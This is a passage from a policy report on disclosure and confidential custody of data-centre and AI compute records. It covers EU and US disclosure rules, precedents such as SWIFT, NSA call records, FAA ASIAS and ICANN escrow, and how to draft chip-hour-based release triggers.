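Article 5(5) classes everything in an individual report as commercially confidential, including how much water a data centre takes in. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had pressed for the clause. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* sets Microsoft's proposed wording beside the regulation's, and the two are nearly identical. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and urged the Commission to drop it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

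The clause isn't wrong just because its wording was copied, and the EU directive behind the regulation already exempted trade secrets from publication. The legal objection is more serious, because EU law on access to environmental information normally requires an authority to weigh commercial harm against the public interest in each case. Article 5(5) settles the question in advance for every data centre, so nobody has to show that a particular figure would cause harm.

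Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) tested the clause by making freedom-of-information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators. They describe meeting a "wall of silence". Lighthouse Reports has since complained to the committee that reviews compliance with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information. The committee is not a court, and its decision may take years.

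Some information about individual data centres may appear sooner. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme that would give each data centre above 500 kilowatts a sustainability label. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027, after a two-month period in which Parliament and the member states could object. It is unclear whether either has done so. Peters' *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) gives the objections of a trade association for technology companies.

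Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) criticises the labels for rating efficiency and leaving out the quantities. The criticism is correct, but the omission is also why ratios are useful for disclosure control. A power usage effectiveness of 1.2 could describe a data centre of one megawatt or a thousand, so it reveals little about scale to either a competitor or residents worried about their reservoir.

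### The proposed American survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed a similar collection on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarises the official notice. The annual survey, Form EIA-872, would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking almost nine hours. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year.

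The notice does not list the questions or state whether operators must answer. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), EIA ran three voluntary pilots this year, for which it identified 196 companies, and in April it announced plans for a mandatory survey. Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had asked for a mandatory survey.

EIA would publish only aggregates, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. This law lets an agency use companies' answers for statistical purposes only, which excludes regulation and law enforcement. An official who wilfully discloses a company's answers can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. This protection is much stronger than a promise in a privacy policy, but the wording of an agency's pledge can change. EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) explains that a 2015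 cybersecurity law, which introduced screening of federal internet traffic, forced the agency to revise its pledge to respondents.

A custodian that collects compute records under a pledge to use them only for statistics cannot later give a named developer's file to a regulator, even if the release trigger is well drafted. To allow both uses, it would have to collect the records for both purposes from the start and tell the providers so, or run two separate collections.

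Researchers may be able to use confidential data instead of relying on the published totals. In *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments*, EIA seeks approval to collect security information from people who want access to its confidential data. The first notice, in December 2025, received no comments.

Collecting the data on a different form could weaken the survey's protection. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular collection from electricity companies. EIA publishes much of the Form 861 data company by company. If it published the new figures the same way, those for a small utility with one large data centre among its customers would reveal that data centre's electricity use.

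### Bills that would publish each site

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in late October 2026, would make EIA publish what it collects about existing and proposed data centres rather than keep it confidential. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that this would include ownership, energy and water use, costs that could be passed on to other utility customers, and any nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Companies that failed to report, or gave misleading information, could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

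The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, the bill on yearly environmental reports from large AI data centres, is milder. Operators would send the reports to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish them without confidential commercial information. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agency would first seek corrective action from an operator that failed to report, and could impose a penalty after six months, but the bill sets no amount. The confidentiality exception could matter more than the penalty, because if operators can label their electricity use confidential, the public may see little more than it does in Europe.

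Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. If Vindman's bill became law and the proposed survey also went ahead, EIA would have to publish some of the same facts from one form that it had promised to keep confidential on another, possibly for the same respondents.

### What the public and the companies can fairly claim

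A national total is little use to someone who wants to know how a nearby data centre affects the water supply. It also can't show whether a particular company has kept a promise to pay its share of grid costs, which Warren wants the survey partly to check. These questions are becoming more important as data centres use more electricity. *Information is Power* (2026), by the American AI-policy group ARI, cites a projection that their share of US electricity will rise from 4.4% to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

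The companies' claim to trade secrecy is strongest where one AI developer occupies a whole site. Suppose such a site uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of 100 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a competitor can estimate that about 71,000 chips were running. The estimate would be rough, but it could still reveal the scale of the developer's work. At a site shared by hundreds of customers, a competitor could learn almost nothing about any one of them from the same figure, so the claim is weak, and it is weaker still for water use.

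The security claim is also stronger for some details than for others. Hiding the address of a large data centre achieves little, because the building is visible and the neighbours know about it. A public ranking of sites by power use would help a saboteur more. Adding the names of each site's customers would be worse, and no environmental purpose requires it.

Annual electricity and water figures for shared sites therefore seem safe enough to publish, while sites with a single AI developer might justify ranges or a delay. Customers' chip-hours should stay with the custodian. The custodian would also have to consider what the environmental registers published. Once competitors can look up the electricity use of every large site, they can estimate the smaller firms' compute more closely, and a total that used to pass the p-percent test may no longer be safe to release.

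## What happened when company records were released to the state under written rules?

Some recipients of compute records will need a named company's file, which neither a research environment nor a published total can provide. Governments have obtained companies' operational records under written conditions in at least three fields: international payments, telephone calls and airline safety. In each field, the rules assigned someone to check releases. The clearest evidence of refusals comes from checkers who examined searches one at a time. Checkers who had to approve a broad category of records, or rely on an agency's description of its own work, approved almost everything. One serious breach lasted nearly three years before anyone told these checkers about it.

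### Two checks on payment messages

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries the messages that banks use to instruct payments across borders. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages stored on its American server for the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. In January 2010 SWIFT split its storage into European and American zones, so the Treasury needed European consent to keep getting the European messages. The European Parliament rejected a first deal but accepted a revised one in July, and the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) took effect that August.

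The agreement controls the transfer of messages to the Treasury separately from the Treasury's searches of them. To get a transfer, the Treasury sends SWIFT a request, usually covering four weeks, that lists countries and categories of message. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy with supporting papers and checks it against Article 4. Europol (2011), in a note to the European Parliament, sets out the conditions. Each request must:

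- identify as clearly as possible the data needed to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism or its financing;
- substantiate why the data are necessary;
- be "tailored as narrowly as possible", taking account of analyses of terrorist risk by message type and region;
- leave out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, which covers ordinary euro transfers in Europe.

If Europol approves, SWIFT must send the messages directly to the Treasury. No suspect's name appears in the request, because the messages are transferred in bulk.

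The Treasury's analysts name a subject when they search the messages. Under Article 5, every search must rest on existing information or evidence that gives reason to believe the subject has a link to terrorism or its financing. The analyst must enter that link before the software will run the search. Independent overseers, some appointed by SWIFT and one by the European Commission, can watch searches as they happen, ask for more justification and block any search that seems to break the rules.

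Most of the messages therefore reach the Treasury before anyone has named a suspect. Under a similar arrangement for compute records, the custodian would send an agency monthly usage records for every large customer in a list of countries, and a second group of checkers would watch which customers the officials looked up. Blocking a lookup would limit what officials learned, but the agency would already hold the records.

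### Could Europol tell whether a request was narrow enough?

Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of representatives of national data protection authorities, inspected the arrangement in November 2010, after four requests. It found the requests too general and abstract for Europol to judge whether the data were necessary, yet Europol had approved them all. *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* (2011), by the digital-rights group EDRi, reports that Treasury staff had supplied so much information orally that the inspectors considered a proper audit "impossible". Europol kept part of the inspection report secret, so the public could not compare the finding with the requests. Statewatch's *EU-USA SWIFT DEAL* (2011) criticized this secrecy.

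A joint EU-US review of the agreement's first six months, from August 2010 to January 2011, was much more favourable. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011) quotes its finding that "all of the relevant elements" were in place. This finding and the inspectors' criticism can both be true, since a checking procedure can exist and still give the checker too little information. The reviewers themselves recommended that Europol receive more of the Treasury's reasons in writing.

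Europol defended its work with some evidence of real scrutiny. It had asked for more written information on five of the first eight requests, and it missed its 48-hour deadline on six of the eight, once taking 16 days. It accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations. But it argued that Article 4 allowed "a certain level of abstraction" in requests, because the Treasury had to show a link to terrorism only when it searched for someone.

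The European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012) records 21 more requests between February 2011 and September 2012. Altogether, Europol received 27 requests in the agreement's first 26 months and refused none.

The absence of refusals doesn't prove that Europol approved requests without scrutiny. An applicant who knows what the checker wants will improve a request before sending it, and the Treasury's supporting papers grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012. Three times in 2011, the Treasury also narrowed the types of message it requested, though it did so after its own reviews of which data were useful.

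Europol's position still made refusal unlikely. Under the technical arrangements agreed by the Commission and the Treasury, it could approve a request at once but was supposed to consult the Treasury before refusing one. It also had an interest in the result. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) found that almost half the leads from all searches went to Europol, which had started 52 of the 508 European requests in the previous three years. The Commission wanted Europol to keep its cooperation with the Treasury separate from its checking role, but one agency probably could not do so completely.

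Europol had to decide whether each request minimised the amount of data, but it never saw the data and could not measure how much SWIFT sent. The Treasury has refused to publish the volumes because it thinks terrorists could use them to work out which kinds of payment to avoid.

The joint reviewers of 2012 examined the procedure but did not reassess Europol's decisions, because they held that neither they nor any other monitoring body should replace Europol's operational judgement with "their own less informed judgement". The Joint Supervisory Body and Europol had disagreed about whether necessity was an operational question, a data protection question or both, and the reviewers effectively sided with Europol.

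Later inspections, in 2012 and 2015, had better results. The *Sixth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2017) gives them a positive overall verdict, but repeats that "a massive, regular, data transfer" is in tension with the idea of narrow requests. More paperwork can't remove that tension, because the program depends on holding messages about people nobody yet suspects.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which took over the inspections in 2017, found two practical gaps. First, Europol had never seen the Treasury's yearly analysis of which countries and types of message had produced useful results. This analysis is the best available evidence on whether a category is necessary, but Europol relied on the Treasury's word that it existed and supported the requests (EDPS, 2019). Second, nobody checked that SWIFT and Europol had received the same request. If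 the Treasury had mistakenly sent SWIFT a longer list of countries, Europol could have approved the short list while SWIFT acted on the long one.

The EDPS still thought Europol managed its checks well overall. Its inspectors praised the staff's attention to detail and use of other intelligence. But even competent staff are limited in how well they can check a request when they lack the evidence that would show it is too wide.

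### The searches that overseers blocked

The sixth joint review, which seems to be the latest published, covers December 2018 to November 2021. Europol handled 33 requests in that time, took two days on average and never needed to ask for supplementary information. The overseers verified all 29,807 searches, queried 697 (about one in 43) and blocked 114 (about one in 260) because the search terms were too broad.

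These refusals were few, but they show that the overseers could judge and refuse a particular search by comparing its search term with the reason the analyst had typed in. They finished their reviews within one working day. Even when they reviewed a search after it was run, the Treasury passed nothing on until they had finished. The workload was also manageable, since the analysts ran about 828 searches a month, or roughly ten per working day for each of the four overseers the review mentions.

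The review gives little evidence of how well the overseers judged the link to terrorism, because it reports that every blocked search was blocked for being too broad. An overseer can ask for more justification, but the agency that wants the search supplies it.

The review team also checked a sample of 20 searches and found no breach, but so small a sample is limited evidence. If one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no breaches about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If only 1% of searches broke the rules, a reviewer would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one breach. The team also couldn't see some information in the 20 files because it was too secret. It did have access to the logs of every search, though, while the 2012 reviewers had checked no logs.

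During the same three years, the number of messages SWIFT sent rose slightly. Searches fell to 828 a month, from 1,115 a month in the previous period, partly because of the pandemic. The annual analysis led the Treasury to recommend dropping two message types and three jurisdictions, and adding three other jurisdictions to follow violent extremists with racial or ethnic motives. It is unclear whether Europol now receives the analysis itself.

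### Telephone records under the suspicion test

The American telephone programme began with even less separation between the agency and the records. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ordered telephone companies to send the National Security Agency (NSA) records of nearly all their customers' calls every day. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not their content. The NSA could start a search only from a number for which it had "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a link to a listed terrorist organisation, meaning that an official had to be able to state facts that would make a sensible person suspect the link. Analysts could then follow calls outward from that number for up to three steps.

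NSA officials decided whether each number passed the test. The court renewed the programme about every 90 days based on the government's reports, so it checked the rules and the agency's account of its compliance, but not the searches themselves.

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that this account was wrong. Every day, NSA software had been comparing new records with an "alert list" of telephone numbers that interested its analysts. The agency had told the court that numbers went on the list only after passing the suspicion test, but only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers then on the list had passed. Some staff had apparently believed that the test applied only to searches of stored records, not to automatic comparison with new ones. The agency said that no single person had understood the whole system.

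Judge Reggie Walton concluded in March 2009 that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The agency then needed the court's approval for each number, except in emergencies, until it regained the authority to approve numbers itself in September.

The suspicion test was fairly clear, but people disagreed about what counted as a search, and that disagreement led to the breach. A rule for compute records could fail in the same way if it limited when an official may open a customer's file but did not cover software that compares every new bill with a watch list. The judge had no way to discover the practice because nobody sent the court a log, which would have shown that nine out of ten numbers lacked approval.

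### Records that stayed with the carriers

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the bulk transfers. From late November that year, carriers kept their own records, and the NSA needed a court order to get them. An application had to include a "specific selection term" that identified a person, an account or a personal device, and facts supporting a reasonable articulable suspicion that the term was linked to international terrorism. The court could now refuse a request for a particular number before any records left the company.

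An order could run for 180 days. The carrier first supplied records of calls to and from the selected number, and the government could then get the call records of every number that had been in contact with it. According to a 2020 report on the programme by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog, the NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. These totals include duplicates and records involving numbers that businesses use for marketing. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million different telephone numbers.

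These figures came from very few targets. POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, an analysis by a campaign group for government accountability, counts 11 new targets in 2018 and 40 under orders from late 2017 that may have carried over. It divides by 40 to get an average of "at least" 484,313 telephone numbers per target. If the 11 new targets were in addition to the 40, the average falls to about 380,000, so "at least" is too strong. Either average is surprisingly high for a law that required a specific term.

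Most of the growth comes from the second step. If a target's number has been in contact with 600 others, and each of those with another 600, the order can reach 360,000 numbers. Few people call 600 numbers, but a pharmacy, an airline's helpline or an automated marketing service is in touch with many thousands, and having one such number among the target's contacts is enough to bring them all into the order. Compute customers are similarly connected through resellers, shared billing accounts and parent companies. An order for one customer "and associated accounts" could bring in thousands of unrelated firms that buy through the same reseller.

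The arrangement failed because the quality of the records was poor. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had begun deleting all the call records it had received under the Act since 2015. Because of technical irregularities, some carriers had sent records that the agency had no authority to receive, and it could not separate these from the lawful ones. In a separate statement in the board's report, PCLOB members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc credited the agency with considerable efforts to prevent a recurrence, but the errors recurred.

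The court could do nothing about this, because it approved the telephone numbers but never saw what the carriers sent back. The carriers had designed their records for billing and running a network. Felten and LeBlanc noted that using such business records for intelligence is complex, and the same problem could arise with a cloud provider's bills. Before sending an extract, a custodian would need to check that it contains only the customer, dates and fields the rule allows, because the recipient may be unable to tell afterwards.

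The programme cost more than $100 million over three years. According to the board's report, the NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from the records, and only two contained information the FBI did not already have. One of the two led the FBI to look into a person, but it took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, and its legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

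Keeping the records with the companies was still an improvement. The agency no longer held nearly everyone's call records, and annual statistics, more than the court's approval of each phone number, showed the public that a handful of orders under a narrow-sounding condition could release a very large volume of records.

### Airline data that the regulator sees only in aggregate

American airlines share some of their most sensitive operational records through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, started it with the industry in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA, holds and analyses the airlines' data. Of the three systems, this one comes closest to having a third-party custodian, although the FAA pays for the work and MITRE depends on the agency for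 much else.

The data come mostly from two voluntary schemes. In one, airlines analyse the readings that aircraft record on routine flights, which show, for example, whether pilots approached a runway too fast. In the other, pilots and other staff report hazards and mistakes, including their own. A safety analyst at one airline might dismiss three odd warnings near an airport in a year, but combining them with data from forty other airlines may reveal a badly designed approach route.

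Unlike the other two systems, ASIAS has no trigger for releasing named records, because those records are not supposed to reach the regulator through it. An executive board, co-chaired by the FAA and the industry, approves the questions that MITRE studies. The FAA then receives combined results that do not identify an airline or a pilot. Each airline can compare its own rates with the industry's but cannot see a competitor's.

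Separate rules limit enforcement. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using an airline's flight data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". The staff reporting scheme has similar exceptions for crime, drugs, alcohol and deliberate falsification. A committee with members from the FAA, the airline and usually the union reviews each report, so an FAA official does see individual cases, under a promise about how the agency will treat them. The FAA may still act on a violation it learns of independently.

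Federal law protects voluntarily submitted safety information from public disclosure, with exceptions. For example, the FAA may disclose it to correct a continuing danger or support a criminal investigation. These exceptions give officials some discretion, but a pilot who reports an honest mistake can usually predict what will happen.

The airlines take part because no airline flies enough to learn about rare hazards from its own data alone, and a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from the others. They also know that a candid report won't normally lead to a fine or a newspaper story. If the FAA began using ASIAS to choose airlines to punish, the airlines could stop contributing, and pilots would stop reporting well before the airlines did.

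The confidentiality terms sometimes keep officials from using the system's data. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2013 that FAA safety inspectors had little access to ASIAS, partly because of those terms. An inspector responsible for one airline's safety could therefore be unable to see a problem that MITRE's analysts could find in that airline's data.

Collecting information also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board searched existing flight data and voluntary reports. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart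 horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have found the pattern before the accident. A rule that permits a release achieves little unless someone has a duty to look for the danger and report it.

AI developers might accept an arrangement like ASIAS for studying faults in data centres or attempted thefts of models, because each would learn from the others' records. The same arrangement would not help an export-control agency that needs to know who rented 20,000 chips. The developer gains nothing from releasing that record and may be penalised for what it shows, so the custodian could not rely on the developer to provide it voluntarily.

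### Did the checkers see enough to refuse?

The table compares what each checker could examine before a release or search went ahead. It covers releases and searches separately for the SWIFT agreement and the telephone programme.

| Release or search | Checker | What the checker saw | What the checker did not see | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly transfer of SWIFT messages | Europol | Countries, message types and the Treasury's reasons | The messages, their number and, at least until 2019, the analysis of which were useful | None in the first 27 requests |
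| Search of SWIFT messages | Overseers | Each search and the stated link to terrorism | Evidence that the Treasury did not supply | 114 of 29,807 in three years |
| NSA searches, 2006 to early 2009 | Court | The agency's description of its searches | The searches themselves | None until the Justice Department reported the breach |
| Telephone records from carriers, 2015 to 2019 | Court | Each selection term and the facts behind the suspicion | The records the carriers would send | Unclear |
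| ASIAS studies | Executive board | The question MITRE would study | Other airlines' individual records | Unclear |

Refusal counts are an imperfect measure, since a good applicant withdraws or corrects a bad request and a timid checker may refuse nothing. The SWIFT overseers still had the strongest position, because they saw specific searches as they happened, could demand an explanation and could stop the results from going further. Europol had comparable legal power over the transfers but much less information on which to base a refusal.

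The court that approved telephone numbers after 2015 could also make a specific decision, but it did not see what happened afterwards. A custodian of compute records would need someone to check both the request and the extract that staff prepare in response. The workload should be manageable because, even if several agencies used the custodian, it would probably receive far fewer requests than the 828 searches a month that the SWIFT overseers handle.

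The conditions for releasing compute records can be easier to check than those for payment and telephone records. A checker cannot easily confirm a person's link to terrorism without trusting an intelligence agency's account of the evidence. But if release depends on chip-hours, the checker can add up the hours on the customer's bills and refuse the release when the total falls short.

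## How could a release trigger for compute records be written?

A rule can let a custodian release a named company's record without leaving much to the custodian's discretion, if the rule depends on something people can count. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, has such rules. It counts the hours a company's systems are down and may bring in another company to run them if the total exceeds a fixed number. A rule for compute records could count chip-hours instead. The drafter would also have to decide who receives the record, what it contains, and what happens if the count is wrong.

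### The ten parts

The table breaks a release trigger into ten parts and gives the closest match to each in the Five Safes.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | Counterpart in the Five Safes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What must happen before a release | None |
| Evidence and standard of proof | Which records show that it happened, and how sure someone must be | None |
| Eligible requester | Which organisation may receive the record, and which of its staff | Safe people, in part |
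| Purpose | What the recipient may do with it | Safe projects |
| Fields released | Which facts leave the custodian | Safe data |
| Form of access | Whether the recipient gets a copy or reads the record on the custodian's server | Safe settings |
| Time limit | How long the recipient may keep or consult it | Safe projects, in part |
| Decision-maker | Who confirms that the conditions hold | None |
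| Notice and right to object | When the customer hears of the release, and on what grounds it can object | None |
| Expiry | When the rule itself lapses | None |

Half the parts of the trigger have no counterpart in the Five Safes, mainly because a Five Safes assessment starts from an application. "Safe people" is only a partial match, because it covers whether individual users are competent and trustworthy but not whether the tax office should be on the list. "Safe outputs" has no row of its own because an output check would remove the name that a regulator needs.

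Each part also matters more in some rules than in others. A ban on downloading protects a file with thousands of rows, but adds almost nothing if the record is just a name, a total and two dates, because an official can remember them. The purpose and time limits have to protect a record that short.

### A contract that counts hours

ICANN contracts out each domain ending, such as .web, to a company called a registry operator. The operator keeps the list of registered names and answers computers' queries about them, so if its systems fail, websites and email under that ending can stop working. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), its July contract with VeriSign for .web, sets these emergency thresholds:

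| Function | Total downtime in a week |
|---|---|
| Answering queries about domain names | 4 hours |
| Providing valid security signatures for the answers | 4 hours |
| Letting retailers register and change names | 24 hours |
| Running the public directory of registrations, long known as Whois | 24 hours |

The contract also fixes how ICANN measures downtime. For queries, test computers around the world, called probes, try the service every minute. The service counts as down if at least 51% of the probes find it unavailable, and ICANN discards the measurement if fewer than 20 probes are working. The operator may not give the probes special treatment. When downtime reaches 10% of a threshold (24 minutes for queries, 2.4 hours for the directory), ICANN must send its evidence to the operator and work with the operator to find the fault.

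A rule for compute records needs the same kind of detail. A rule triggered by "large-scale use" would leave the custodian to decide how to measure use. If the rule specifies which bills to use, which formula to apply and the minimum data required, two people applying it would get the same answer.

Registry operators must also deposit a copy of their data every day with an independent escrow agent, a company that stores it in case the operator fails. If ICANN notifies the agent in writing that one of eight conditions holds, the agent must give ICANN all the deposits within 24 hours. Some conditions are based on counts. For instance, ICANN can claim the data if the agent has reported five missing or faulty Monday-to-Saturday deposits within thirty days and the operator has not fixed the problem within seven days of a warning. Others depend on a formal event, such as the end of the contract,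 a bankruptcy filing or an official order. One is much vaguer and applies if the operator has "ceased to conduct its business in the ordinary course".

A custodian of compute records shouldn't copy every term of the escrow contract. Under that contract, the agent doesn't have to check that ICANN's notice is true, the agent releases all the data at once, and ICANN gets a perpetual licence to use the data for running or transferring the domain. Those terms are reasonable for keeping websites working after a company has failed. But a regulator that receives a compute record may go on to fine the company, so someone other than the regulator should verify that the condition for release has been met, and the record should contain only what the regulator needs.

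The treatment of missing deposits is worth copying, though. The quantity threshold would be useless if a compute provider could hide a customer by sending no records. The custodian's rules should treat a missed deposit as a separate event, with a short period to correct it and then an inspection.

### What happened when operators crossed the thresholds

The .nowruz domain, run by the Istanbul company Asia Green IT System, had about a dozen registered names in 2024. According to Domain Incite, a trade news site, ICANN seems to have noticed on a Friday that the domain's directory had been down for 24 hours in a week. ICANN called the operator the same day and issued a breach notice on the Monday. On 3 July, ICANN (2024) announced that it was placing .nowruz in its emergency programme.

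Four other domains belonging to the same company had broken the same requirement, but ICANN did not take them over at first because nobody had registered names under them. Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* reported that ICANN did so about a week later. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, became the emergency operator for all five.

The measurement was right, but it did not show the cause. CoCCA, the contractor that ran the systems, explained in a comment on Domain Incite that it had ended its contract with Asia Green and switched the services off one by one, and that there had been no technical failure. In an earlier case, in 2017, the operator of .wed, which sold names to couples planning weddings, had 39 names left and a technical contract about to expire. It turned its directory off for a week, apparently on purpose, so that ICANN would step in and keep its customers'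 names working.

ICANN did not take over .gdn, although downtime in that domain's directory exceeded the emergency threshold in March and April 2021 and Domain Incite reported similar failures in 2018 and 2019. Instead, ICANN sent a breach notice and asked for a plan to prevent another failure. It had this choice because the contract describes thresholds that "would cause" an emergency transition, but the clause that gives ICANN the power says only that it "may" appoint an emergency operator. The restraint was probably sensible, since the operator had restored the service by 2 April and .gdn had nearly 11,000 names. But an outsider who knew only the downtime figures could not have predicted which operator would lose its domain.

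Emergency operation can also last a long time. ICANN ended the .wed contract in October 2020, nearly three years after Nominet took over, and in May 2021 it was still planning to look for a successor (ICANN, 2021). Domain Incite reported in 2024 that nothing had come of the plan. ICANN's *Termination of the Registry Agreement for .nowruz* (2024) ended that contract on 21 December, yet IANA, which keeps the central register of domain endings, lists the emergency programme as the organisation responsible for the domain. The contract has a condition for returning the domain to an operator that has fixed its problems, but no deadline for ending emergency operation. A rule that gives an agency temporary access to compute records should set a date by which that access must end.

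### When the event cannot be counted

If a rule released compute records after a "serious incident" at a data centre, the custodian would have to decide whether that term covered an attempted theft of an AI model or a fault that harmed nobody. The custodian would have to choose between annoying an agency and exposing a customer, and either side could call the decision biased. Even a term that looks clear can need interpretation, as "search" did in the NSA's telephone programme.

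The drafter can often avoid this by tying the release to a dated act, such as a judge's order or an incident report that the law requires the customer to file. The act still requires judgement, but from someone with the authority to exercise it, and it produces a document that an auditor can find later. Where no such act exists, the rule should name the person who decides and require written reasons.

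Forecasts, which can trigger the duty to notify under the EU AI Act, pose a milder version of the same problem. A customer that reserves 20,000 chips for six months will probably cross a high threshold, but it may cancel. The custodian could therefore start its checks when the customer reserves the chips, but release the customer's name only after the customer has crossed the threshold.

### Day 145

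Providers can estimate a customer's compute with a formula that Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out for audits of cloud companies:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose a customer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

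20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked American order, after 12.5 million seconds, or 144.7 days. The customer therefore crosses the threshold on day 145, and the bills would show about 69 million chip-hours.

The result depends heavily on details that a drafter might overlook.

| Change to the example | When the customer crosses 10^26 FLOP |
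|---|---|
| Utilisation is 30% | Day 193 |
| Utilisation is 50% | Day 116 |
| The customer has 200,000 chips | Day 15 |
| The rule counts only the last 90 days | Never, because 90 days of use comes to 6.2 × 10^25 |

Bills don't show utilisation, so the rule has to set a utilisation figure, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for cases where nobody can measure it. The rule also has to set each chip's peak rate, because chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report twice a year, but a customer with 200,000 chips could finish its training run months before the report, so weekly deposits would suit a custodian better.

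A trigger that counts compute over 365 days covers the customer in the example, but it also covers any customer who keeps about 7,900 such chips busy all year, even if the customer only uses them to answer chatbot users' questions. A shorter period would cover fewer of those customers, but it would also miss slower training runs.

Counting all of a customer's use removes one loophole. Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further for particular tasks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends adding fine-tuning to the total if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. A custodian that adds up bills includes fine-tuning automatically, although it can't tell from the bills which model the customer was working on.

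Bills are also better evidence than regulators have had so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that compute thresholds in three jurisdictions all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. A custodian can compare a provider's bills with its stock of chips. A provider that owns 50,000 chips cannot honestly bill more than 1.2 million chip-hours a day. If it leaves out a large customer, it has to explain why so many expensive chips seemed idle.

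### What it costs to join the records

Now suppose the customer rents 10,000 chips from each of two providers. By day 145, each provider has billed the customer for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold. Neither provider's bills alone would reach the threshold until day 290, by which time the training run would probably be over. A custodian that combines the two sets of bills would see the customer cross the threshold on day 145.

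To join records from two suppliers, the custodian must know that the accounts belong to the same company. That usually takes a legal name, a registration number and information about owners, and sometimes payment details. The joined record is more sensitive than either original because it shows nearly all the developer's rented computing power in one place. It also shows how the developer divides its business among suppliers, which would help each supplier in its next price negotiation. The custodian could also join records from unrelated companies by mistake, since two start-ups may share an investor or buy through the same reseller.

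Sharing the data directly between providers would be worse than using a custodian, because with a custodian providers need never see each other's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing platform for cloud providers, like the ones banks use to detect fraud. But cloud providers compete with one another, and some also compete with their customers. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to publish guidance on how antitrust law applies to such exchanges.

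The custodian can further protect customers' privacy by adding up coded records first. Each provider would use the same secret key to turn customers' registration numbers into codes, so a company would have the same code at every provider. The custodian could then add up the usage under each code without seeing any names. Customers wouldn't be fully anonymous, because staff may recognise the biggest ones from their totals, and anyone who obtained the key could work out the codes for a list of known companies. Subsidiaries of the same company have different registration numbers, so someone has to examine ownership before the custodian can combine their usage.

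Leaving accounts below a minimum size out of the joining would protect many ordinary businesses, but the drafter should set that minimum well below 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Four such sites would have as many chips as the customer in the example.

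### A hundred false alarms

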